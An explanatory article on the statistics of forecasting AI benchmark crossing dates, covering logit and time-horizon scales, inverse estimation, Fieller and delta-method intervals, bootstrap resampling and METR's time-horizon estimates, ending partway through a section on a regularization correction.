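# From Capability Trends to Crossing Dates: How Uncertainty Carries Through

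## From pass rates to a predicted crossing date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Forecasters plot each model's score against its release date, fit a line to the points and extend it to a chosen threshold, such as a 95% pass rate or the ability to finish a task that takes a person a month. The crossing date is the date on which the line reaches that threshold.

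METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's first report on the method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the length of task AI models could complete had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A forecaster who extends that trend to month-long tasks needs more than this interval to put an error bar on the date. The interval describes only the speed of the trend, and the date also depends on where the trend stands now and how far it still has to go.

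### From task results to a straight line

An AI model attempts each task, often several times, and a scoring program records each attempt as a success or failure. The pass rate is the share of successes. The forecaster converts the pass rates, or the task results behind them, to a scale on which progress over time looks roughly linear. The forecaster then fits a line to the converted scores by model release date and calculates when the line reaches the threshold. An error at any step affects all the later steps.

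Forecasters convert the pass rate because it cannot exceed 100%, while a rising straight line eventually does. They commonly use one of three scales.

The simplest transformation is the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A pass rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and a pass rate of 80% has a logit of 1.39. A gain of a given size raises the logit more when the pass rate is near 100%. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.81, and going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. Because the logit stretches differences at very high and very low pass rates, it also magnifies measurement noise there.

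Ability scores come from item response theory, a family of statistical methods for scoring tests. The forecaster uses the whole table of results to estimate every task's difficulty and every AI model's ability together. In the simplest version, the logit of the chance of success is ability minus difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 2 therefore has a logit of 1, or a 73% chance of success, on a task with a difficulty of 1. The zero point is arbitrary because only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

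METR's scale replaces abstract difficulty with human time. For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and σ turns a logit back into a probability. When t equals h the logit is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the AI model's time horizon. The trend line then runs through the logarithm of h. In base 2, a horizon of 64 minutes becomes 6 and a horizon of 128 minutes becomes 7, which makes one unit one doubling. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a little under twelve doublings.

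A log horizon is an ability score in other units if difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and all the AI models share one steepness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the first condition on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in horizon.

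When two scales are related nonlinearly, a trend that is straight on one is curved on the other, so the two can give different crossing dates for the same threshold. Changing only the units does not affect the date, because multiplying every score by five, for example, makes both the slope and the remaining distance five times as large.

### Solving for the date

Let t now stand for release date, t̄ for the average release date in the sample and y for the converted score. The fitted line is

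y = a + b(t − t̄)

with a the height of the line at the average date and b its slope. Set y equal to the threshold c and solve:

t* = t̄ + (c − a)/b

In an invented example, the average release date is 1 January 2025. The trend line is at 6 on that date (a horizon of 64 minutes) and rises by two doublings a year. The threshold is 12, or 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours). The remaining six doublings take three years, so the predicted crossing date is the start of 2028.

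Both a and b are estimates, so the wait (c − a)/b is a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Suppose the slope could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5. That range is symmetric about 2, but the waits at its ends are 4 years and 2.4 years, so the crossing could come a year late or only seven months early. If the line also starts one doubling lower than the forecaster thought, the wait at the lowest slope rises to 4.7 years. As the slope approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, and if a flat trend is consistent with the data, an exact interval for the ratio has no latest date.

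The problem is much older than AI benchmarks. In *investr*, a paper on statistical software, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014) call it inverse estimation, which means using a value of the response to estimate the unknown value of the explanatory variable. *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, an engineering handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through an example in which pressure equals 7.749 plus 3.930 times temperature. A pressure reading of 178 implies a temperature of 43.3, with a 95% interval of 41.1 to 45.6. NIST points out that the estimated temperature is not linear in the fitted constants, even though the model is a straight line. The interval is still almost symmetric because the data determine the slope precisely. The asymmetry is noticeable when a trend is fitted to only a dozen or so points and the threshold lies beyond the last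 of them, as is often the case for AI.

### What the conversion does to an interval

The skew arises because an increasing transformation, such as the one from logits to pass rates, keeps values in the same order but can change the distances between them. If 90% of the plausible logits lie below 4, then 90% of the corresponding pass rates lie below the pass rate for a logit of 4. Percentiles, including the median, therefore carry over directly, but means, widths and symmetry generally do not. For example, a logit interval of 2 to 4 centred on 3 becomes a pass-rate interval of 88.1% to 98.2% around 95.3%, extending about seven percentage points below that value and three above it.

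A steeper slope means a shorter wait, so the 10th percentile of the slope gives the 90th percentile of the wait. If slopes of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are equally likely in the invented trend, the median wait is 3 years, the same as the wait implied by the median slope, but the mean wait is 3.13 years. A forecaster who averages the dates will therefore predict a later crossing than one who takes the median from the same evidence.

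This works for one uncertain quantity at a time. A crossing date depends on two, the slope and the level, so the forecaster has to know how their errors vary together. Combining the 10th percentile of the slope with the 10th percentile of the level does not in general give the 10th or the 90th percentile of the date.

### One doubling of level, one doubling time

On the time-horizon scale the slope b counts doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is D = 1/b and the formula becomes

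t* = t̄ + (c − a)D

Suppose every measured time horizon is twice what it should be. The correct a is then lower by 1, and the crossing date moves later by one doubling time, D. More generally, an error by a factor of k in the level of the horizon moves the date by log₂ k doubling times. With a doubling time of 207 days, even a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doubling times, or 1.9 years.

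Kwa and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that errors in speed matter more than errors in level. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At the 218-day doubling time they use for this illustration, the trend takes 4.8 years to reach a month. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8, because the formula multiplies an error in D by the number of doublings remaining but counts an error in a only once.

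The comparison somewhat understates how much errors in the level matter, because a doubling time that is wrong by a factor of two would lie far outside the reported interval. An error of 19% in the doubling time, roughly the half-width of that interval, would move the date by about 0.9 years, as would misjudging the level by a factor of slightly less than three.

The rule also assumes that an error shifts the whole line equally, which is often a fair assumption for errors that come from the choice of tasks. Tasks of the same human length differ widely in how hard AI models find them, so a sample that happens to contain easy ones raises every AI model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust their slope more than any single horizon. An error in one AI model's horizon moves the line less but can tilt it, especially if that AI model is at the beginning or end of the series.

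### The trend and the individual AI model

"When will AI reach the threshold?" can mean when the trend line gets there or when an actual AI model does. The two dates can differ because actual models lie above and below the line. Penn State's lesson on simple linear regression, *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, illustrates the same distinction with data on skin-cancer deaths and latitude in 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the fitted line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all places at that latitude is 145 to 156, while the 95% prediction interval for one place is 111 to 189, seven times as wide.

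The two standard errors differ by a single term:

- for the line: s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)
- for a new observation: s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s measures the scatter of the points about the line, and n is the number of points. The extra 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation itself. More data can shrink the other terms towards zero, but not this one. Both errors grow with distance from the average x. At 28 degrees north, far from the average latitude, the confidence interval is 30 deaths wide instead of 11. In a forecast, x is the release date, and dividing the vertical error by the slope gives a rough error for the crossing date.

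Penn State says the formulas apply only within the range of the data. A future crossing date is outside that range, so every such forecast breaks this condition. The formula still returns a number, but that number is based on the assumption that the line stays straight.

Scatter also means the first AI model to pass a threshold can arrive before the crossing date. OpenAI's o3 lay well above Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend (p = 0.006). It may have been unusually good for its date, or the trend may already have sped up, but one data point is not enough to tell which.

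### Redrawing the data

Formulas for standard errors need assumptions about how the errors behave. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced a general alternative and tried it on problems including ratios and regression lines. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the forecaster draws 100 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. If an AI model passed 80 of the original tasks, its score will be between 76 and 84 in roughly three redraws out of four. The forecaster redraws the tasks thousands of times and repeats the whole analysis each time, down to the crossing date. The middle 95% of these dates form the interval, which therefore reflects the skew in the dates without a special formula for ratios.

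The uncertainty that the interval covers depends on what the forecaster redraws. A task bootstrap redraws the tasks and keeps the same AI models, which shows how far the date would move with other tasks of the same kind. A model bootstrap redraws the models and keeps the tasks. METR's version redraws groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. None of these procedures can draw anything absent from the data.

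### Where the errors come from

Published forecasts share several sources of error. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks to represent a far larger body of software work. Attempts also add noise, since an AI model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the attempts helps less than it would if they were independent. In METR's later data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, while a fit that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%. The sample of AI models is even smaller than the sample of tasks, with only twelve at the frontier between 2019 and 2025 in METR's first analysis.

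Forecasts in time horizons also depend on human task times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the later data, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement from timed successes. Measured times depend on who does the task. On a few of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for every task, measuring against maintainers would shorten all horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. With a 207-day doubling time, the crossing date would be 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

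The predicted date also depends on the assumed shape of the growth curve. A steady exponential fitted METR's first series very well (R² of at least 0.96), and Kwa and colleagues judged that a more flexible curve would probably overfit the twelve points. They also noted that a curve that later levels off looks much like an exponential early on, so a good fit to the past does not rule out a plateau.

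The last source of error is a change in the trend itself. New training methods or automated AI research could speed it up, and limits on computing power could slow it down. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to such changes and to the question of whether benchmark tasks resemble real work, but they leave both out of their error bars.

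## A worked benchmark: five AI models, 100 tasks and a 95% threshold

The benchmark in this section is invented and small enough to work through by hand. It has 100 tasks, each scored pass or fail. Five AI models, released six months apart, each attempt every task once. The forecaster wants to know when the trend will reach a 95% pass rate.

| Release date (years) | Tasks passed | Logit | Standard error of the logit |
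|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −2.44 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 25 | −1.10 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 80 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

The pass rates follow the lower part of an S-curve, while their logits rise by 1.2 to 1.45 every half-year, which is close to a straight line. A 95% pass rate has a logit of 2.94, so the newest AI model is about 1.6 logits short of the threshold.

### Noise at extreme pass rates

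If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool and an AI model would pass a share p of that pool, its score on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%, 2.2 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. Measured in percentage points, scores near 0% or 100% therefore look the most precise.

The logit reverses the order. A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error of the logit is

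1/(p(1−p)) × √(p(1−p)/n) = 1/√(np(1−p))

This comes to 0.20 at 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. At 100% the formula divides by zero, and the logit is infinite. Statisticians call noise that differs in size between data points heteroscedastic.

The oldest AI model in the example passed two of the 100 tasks. Had it passed one, its logit would have been 0.70 lower, and had it passed three, 0.42 higher. For an AI model at 55%, passing one more or one fewer task changes the logit by only 0.04.

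### Weighting the points

Ordinary least squares treats all five logits as equally reliable. It gives a slope of 2.64 logits a year and a crossing date of 2.56. The slope depends most on the first and last AI models in the series, and the first also has the noisiest logit. Each point contributes to the slope's sampling variance in proportion to the variance of its logit times the square of its distance from the average date. The first AI model, which passed only two of the 100 tasks, accounts for 83% of the slope's sampling variance.

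Weighted least squares corrects this by weighting each logit by the inverse of its variance, so the weight here is np(1−p). The weights run from 1.96 for the oldest AI model to 24.75 for the one at 55%. The slope becomes 2.57 logits a year, its standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.23, and the crossing date is 2.58.

The estimate has hardly moved, because the five points lie so close to a line that any sensible fit goes through them. But the weighted fit is much less sensitive to luck. If the oldest AI model had passed one task or three instead of two, the crossing date would have been 2.46 or 2.63 without weights, and 2.56 or 2.61 with them.

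Weighting is also flawed, because the weights come from the same noisy scores as the logits. An AI model that happens to pass one task instead of two gets a lower logit and also half the weight. Binomial regression (also called logistic regression) avoids this because it never computes a logit from an observed score. It assumes that the logit of the true pass rate follows a line, and finds the line that makes the observed counts of 2, 8, 25, 55 and 80 most probable. On these data it also gives a date of 2.58.

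### Scores of 0 and 100%

The three methods differ more when an AI model passes all the tasks or none of them. Suppose a sixth AI model, released at year 3, passed all 100. The fitted trend implies a true pass rate of 98.2% for that model and a 17% chance of a perfect score, so this would not be strange. But a perfect score has an infinite logit, which neither form of least squares can use.

A common correction for a perfect score adds half a pass and half a failure to the count, which gives ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.30 with a standard error of about 1.4. This value partly depends on the number of tasks, since a perfect score would become 3.04 on 10 tasks and 7.60 on 1,000. The effect on a weighted fit is small because the corrected point carries less than 1% of the total weight. An unweighted fit would count the point as much as any other, even though its value mostly reflects how many tasks the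 benchmark has.

Binomial regression can use a perfect score without correction, because it only computes the probability of 100 passes at each pass rate the line might predict. Dropping the sixth AI model leaves the date at 2.58, while the half-count correction with weights moves it to 2.55 and binomial regression to 2.51. Dropping perfect scores is the worst of these choices because it removes the AI models that score highest, which makes progress look slower.

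A similar problem affects the error bar on a single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual normal approximation, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the AI model that passed two tasks, this interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for one with a perfect score it has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true pass rates. At 100 tasks, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The standard bootstrap interval was also too narrow.

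They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's 1927 interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate pass rate instead of the one implied by the observed score. Wilson's interval is 0.6% to 7.0% for two passes and 96.3% to 100% for a perfect score. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary. These intervals are better error bars for a chart of scores, but they don't give the forecaster a value to use when fitting a line. Binomial regression addresses that problem more directly.

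### Repeated attempts and related tasks

The sample size in the binomial formula should be the number of independent tasks, though many evaluators run each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, so the later ones add little information about other tasks. Treating five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent trials divides every standard error by √5, or about 2.24, which understates the uncertainty.

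Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how little. They ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two different prompts. About 80% of the time, an AI model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. They summarise this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between problems. Its median was 0.744. Pooling R attempts per task understates the variance by a factor called the design effect:

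1 + (R − 1)ρ

With five attempts this is 3.98, so the pooled interval should be about twice as wide. A check that resampled problems first and then attempts gave almost the same ratio, 2.05.

On the invented benchmark, a correlation of 0.744 would make 500 attempts equivalent to about 126 independent tasks, and even unlimited attempts equivalent to only 134. If the five pass rates stayed the same, treating all the attempts as independent would give a 95% interval for the crossing date of 2.48 to 2.70. The design effect widens it to 2.39 to 2.83, which is only slightly narrower than the interval from one attempt per task.

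How much repetition helps depends on the tasks. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and repeated attempts can remove up to two-thirds of the variance. In the programming data, the median limit is about a quarter of the variance, because so few problems have a middling chance of success. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much an AI model's answers vary, and leave open whether repetition would help as little at higher temperatures.

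Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction between answer noise and question noise, and notes that averaging attempts reduces only answer noise. He finds that answer noise is usually the larger of the two when an analyst compares two AI models question by question. Extra attempts are therefore more useful for ranking two similar AI models than for estimating how either would do on new tasks.

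The 95% threshold could refer to either of two pass rates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, the pass rate on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, the pass rate on the wider population of similar questions. A forecaster who only wants to know when an AI model will pass 95 of these 100 tasks can ignore the uncertainty from how the tasks were sampled, so the binomial interval is too wide for that purpose. Most forecasts are about a kind of work, though, and have to include that uncertainty.

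Tasks can also resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated from templates, each with many variants that use different names and numbers. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and standard 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

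The correlation within templates was 0.74, so by the formula above 100 such problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. If the invented benchmark had this structure, its interval would stretch from 2.12 to 3.84. That is an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation within repositories of only 0.03 to 0.04. At that level, groups of ten would widen the interval by about 15%.

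A forecaster can try to correct for related tasks by treating each group as a unit. Miller does this with clustered standard errors, which were three times as large as the naive ones on a reading test with several questions per passage. However, the method needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the intervals covered the truth 85% of the time. Resampling whole repositories failed completely when all the tasks came from one repository.

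The calculations below go back to one attempt at each of 100 unrelated tasks.

### The delta method

The weighted line has a slope of b = 2.575 and a height of a = −0.277 at the weighted average date, t̄ = 1.330. As before, the crossing date is t̄ + (c − a)/b, where c = 2.944 is the threshold. The wait, u = (c − a)/b, is 1.251 years.

The delta method replaces this ratio with a straight-line approximation around the estimates. If a is too high by a small amount δa, the predicted date is too early by δa/b. If b is too high by δb, the date is too early by uδb/b. Squaring and averaging these errors gives the variance of the date:

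(v_a + u²v_b + 2u·cov(a, b))/b²

where v_a and v_b are the variances of the height and the slope. Measuring time from the weighted average date makes the covariance zero, which is the reason for choosing that date. The height's variance is one over the sum of the weights, or 0.0145, and the slope's variance is 0.0541. The result is

(0.0145 + 1.565 × 0.0541)/6.63 = 0.0150

which is a standard error of 0.122 years and a 95% interval of 2.34 to 2.82.

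The slope term supplies 85% of the variance, and its contribution grows with the square of the wait. A 50% threshold lies within the range of the data, and the standard error of its crossing date would be 0.05 years, almost all of it from uncertainty in the height of the line.

The formula also assumes that the five AI models' errors are independent, although all five face the same tasks. Shared tasks help when comparing two AI models, because an easy set raises both scores and leaves the difference between them about right. They do not necessarily help when estimating a crossing date. In this example, the AI models at 55% and 80% influence the date most, and raising either score brings it forward, so an unusually easy set of tasks produces two errors that both make the date too early. In the extreme case where each AI model passes every task that its predecessors passed, the standard error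 rises modestly, from 0.122 to 0.134 years. A task bootstrap would account for this correlation automatically.

### Fieller's interval

The delta interval is symmetric by construction, and a wait that depends on 1/b is not. Fieller's theorem, published in 1940, gets around the approximation by turning the question around. For any candidate date t, the gap between the fitted line and the threshold is

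a + b(t − t̄) − c

The gap is a sum rather than a ratio, so if a and b have normal errors, the gap does too. Its variance is v_a + (t − t̄)²v_b. The 95% interval contains every date at which the gap is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

On a chart, these are the dates at which a horizontal line at the threshold lies inside the confidence band around the trend. The band widens away from the average date, so it is wider after the estimated crossing than before it. A later date can therefore be further from the estimate and still fall within the interval. This is generally why intervals for future crossing dates extend further on the late side.

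Solving for the two limits gives a closed form. Let g be the square of 1.96 × SE(b)/b, a measure of how uncertain the slope is relative to its size. The limits are

t̄ + [u ± (1.96/b) × √((1 − g)v_a + u²v_b)]/(1 − g)

When the slope is estimated precisely, g is close to zero and this reduces to the delta method. In the example, g is 0.031 and the interval is 2.37 to 2.87, extending 0.21 years before the estimate and 0.29 years after it. The early end is about 12 days later than the delta method's, and the late end is about 17 days later. Binomial regression gives the same interval to two decimal places.

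The skew grows as the threshold moves farther away. For a 50% pass rate, the interval is 1.35 to 1.54, nearly symmetric around the estimate of 1.44. For 99%, it is 2.93 to 3.64, around an estimate of 3.22.

As g approaches 1, dividing by 1 − g pushes the late limit towards infinity. The value of g is 1 when the slope is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero. When g is above 1, a flat trend is consistent with the data and the interval is unbounded. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that an unbounded interval either excludes only a limited range of values or excludes nothing. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) derives the same cases with a geometric proof.

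A method must be able to return an interval without an end if it is to keep its stated error rate, even though such an interval looks like a failure and a forecaster may prefer to always get two dates. Franz cites a result, which he calls the Gleser-Hwang theorem, that any method that always gives a bounded interval for a ratio will, for some true values, miss the truth far more often than its stated error rate. This applies to the delta method and to a standard bootstrap that takes percentiles of the resampled dates. Reporting only the trends whose intervals are bounded does not help either, because the selected intervals can also fall far short of 95% coverage.

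The theorem matters little when the slope is many standard errors from zero. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) compared the two methods in simulations, using ratios like those web companies track. Fieller's interval seemed more accurate for some distributions at sample sizes of 50 or less, but the delta method performed comparably once corrected for bias, and the paper recommends it for its simplicity. The slope in the invented benchmark is 11 standard errors from zero if binomial noise is the only source of error, so either method will do here, though that changes with the next two steps.

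### Scatter between AI models

The calculation so far assumes that every AI model's true pass rate lies exactly on the trend line. Real models differ in size, training and purpose, so suppose their true logits scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the trend is at 80%, a typical model would then have a true pass rate between 71% and 87%.

The forecaster adds 0.25, the square of 0.5, to the variance of every logit and fits the line again. The added term exceeds the binomial variance for four of the five AI models, so the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest falls from nearly 13 to 2.6. The estimate barely changes, at 2.57, but the standard error of the slope rises from 0.23 to 0.42. Fieller's interval becomes 2.19 to 3.26, more than twice as wide as before.

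Adding tasks would narrow the interval only slightly. With unlimited tasks and the same pass rates, there would be no binomial noise, but the interval would still be 2.23 to 3.07. Only more AI models, or a longer series of them, would narrow it much further.

This is still an interval for the trend line. The statistical software JMP, which bases its limits on Fieller's theorem, also lets users request an interval for an individual response, according to JMP's *Inverse Prediction with Confidence Limits* (2026). For the example, that interval is found by adding the scatter of one more AI model to the variance of the gap. The release date of an AI model whose true pass rate is 95% then ranges from 2.06 to 3.39. This is only slightly wider than the interval for the line because error in the slope accounts for most of the width of both.

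### Five points and three degrees of freedom

The multiplier 1.96 is right when the forecaster knows the size of the noise. Usually the forecaster has to estimate it from the distances between the points and the fitted line, and five points give only a rough estimate. Fitting a height and a slope leaves three of the five degrees of freedom. Student's t distribution allows for the chance that such a small sample underestimates the noise, and with three degrees of freedom the multiplier rises to 3.18. The interval becomes 2.02 to 4.12.

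| Sources of error | Estimate | Delta method | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial noise | 2.58 | 2.34–2.82 | 2.37–2.87 |
| Binomial noise and scatter of 0.5 logits | 2.57 | 2.08–3.06 | 2.19–3.26 |
| The same, with 3.18 in place of 1.96 | 2.57 | 1.78–3.36 | 2.02–4.12 |

The choice between the two methods now matters. The delta interval begins before year 2, when the newest AI model passed only 80 tasks, and it ends nine months too early compared with Fieller's. Fieller's interval runs from 0.55 years before the estimate to 1.55 years after it. Its late side grew much more than its early side because the larger multiplier raised g from 0.10 to 0.26.

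The 3.18 is only a rough correction in this example. According to Franz, the t distribution is exact only under certain conditions, one of which is that the forecaster estimates the overall size of the noise from the data. Here the scatter of 0.5 is assumed. The textbook procedure of estimating the noise from the residuals and multiplying by 3.18 would give a worse answer, because the invented points lie unusually close to their line. With binomial noise alone, a fit this good would occur about 2% of the time. The resulting interval, 2.49 to 2.69, is less than half as wide as the one for binomial noise alone. A forecaster with few AI models should therefore treat the binomial noise as a minimum and look elsewhere for evidence on scatter, for example in older benchmarks with more AI models.

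The multiplier falls quickly with more data points. It is 12.7 with three AI models and 2.23 with 12, the number in METR's first frontier series. With three models, even a slope 11 standard errors from zero, like the one with binomial noise alone, would leave the interval unbounded.

Five AI models can produce the same result if the scatter is large enough. With scatter of 1.25 logits instead of 0.5, the estimated slope is still 2.6 logits a year, but it is only 3.1 standard errors from zero, short of the 3.18 required. Fieller's interval then includes every date after year 1.6. It also includes dates about 60 years or more before the first AI model, because the data are consistent with a line that falls very slightly, which would have been at 95% in the distant past.

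## One AI model's time horizon near the end of the task suite

Every point on METR's trend is an estimate of one AI model's time horizon, with its own error bar. By 2026 the best models could complete most of the tasks in METR's suite. Their estimated horizons then depended on a few long tasks, and on choices in the analysis that had made little difference to the estimates for earlier models.

### From task results to one number

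METR introduced its current task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families. One family might be crossword puzzles of different sizes. An AI model attempts each task six to eight times. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts lower scores as failures.

For each AI model separately, METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier, σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where h is the time horizon, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the steepness. This is the binomial regression from the worked benchmark, with the logarithm of task length in place of the release date. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

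The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the term is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a tenth when β is 0.6. Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so they are not independent estimates. One of the first report's main authors pointed out in a January 2026 METR note that an AI model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

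METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples in the first report.

Resampling only the attempts would miss most of the uncertainty, because repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt, according to METR's page of latest estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

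### Intervals that stay skewed on a log scale

In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note states that its author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

An interval for a horizon is usually lopsided in hours because the trend is in the logarithm of the horizon. If the interval were symmetric in the logarithm, its lower limit would be the estimate divided by some factor, and its upper limit would be the estimate multiplied by the same factor. The last two columns of the table compare the actual factors for the two limits.

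| AI model and suite | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Time Horizon 1.1 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3, Time Horizon 1.1 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | 289 min | 109–1,225 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
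| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that took its values for recent AI models from METR's data file in October 2026. These two figures include a correction that METR made in March, and the other rows predate it.

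For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, whose horizons are well within the suite's range, the two factors are almost equal. For the later AI models the upper factor is larger, so the skew remains after taking the logarithm.

In logits, METR's curve is a straight line, α − β ln t, which reaches 50% at the horizon h, where ln h = α/β. Like a crossing date, the log horizon is therefore a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Its interval is nearly symmetric when the data determine β well around the crossing point, and extends further above the estimate than below it when they do not.

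### Few tasks beyond the horizon

For an AI model with a one-hour horizon, the suite has plenty of easier and harder tasks, which together determine the point where success falls to 50%, but it has almost no harder tasks for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of 16 hours or more, and none over 30 hours.

On its fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which together imply a β of about 0.59. The curve predicts that the model would still pass a 30-hour task 37% of the time. The suite has no tasks long enough for the curve to predict near-certain failure, so the shape of the curve's lower part depends mainly on the assumption that it mirrors the upper part.

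A small change in the curve's steepness, β, can move the horizon a long way. Suppose the data establish that the chance of success on a one-hour task is 81%, as on the curve, but β could be a quarter higher or lower. The steeper curve gives a horizon of 7.3 hours, which is the estimate divided by 1.6, and the shallower one gives 27 hours, which is 2.3 times the estimate.

The first suite had this problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, points out that only 14 of its tasks took between one and four hours, the range that frontier models' horizons crossed that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. One or two successes there would have raised the horizon noticeably.

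A reader commenting on that essay described estimating horizons with local regressions, which rely mainly on tasks of similar length. The overall trend hardly changed, but the intervals were somewhat wider. METR's logistic curve gives more precise estimates because it also uses tasks far from the horizon, but the added precision is real only if the curve has the right shape.

Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. METR's new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one. With the new suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, while the upper limit fell from about 20 hours to 12. But AI models improved faster than the suite grew. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

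Adding long tasks takes a lot of work, because people have to spend days on each one and, as Kwa and colleagues noted, realistic hard tasks often need manual grading. METR nevertheless published a further update in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

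### The regularization error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its code had used regularization, which discourages extreme parameter values by subtracting a penalty from the quantity being maximised. The penalty was proportional to β², so it made every curve slightly too shallow.

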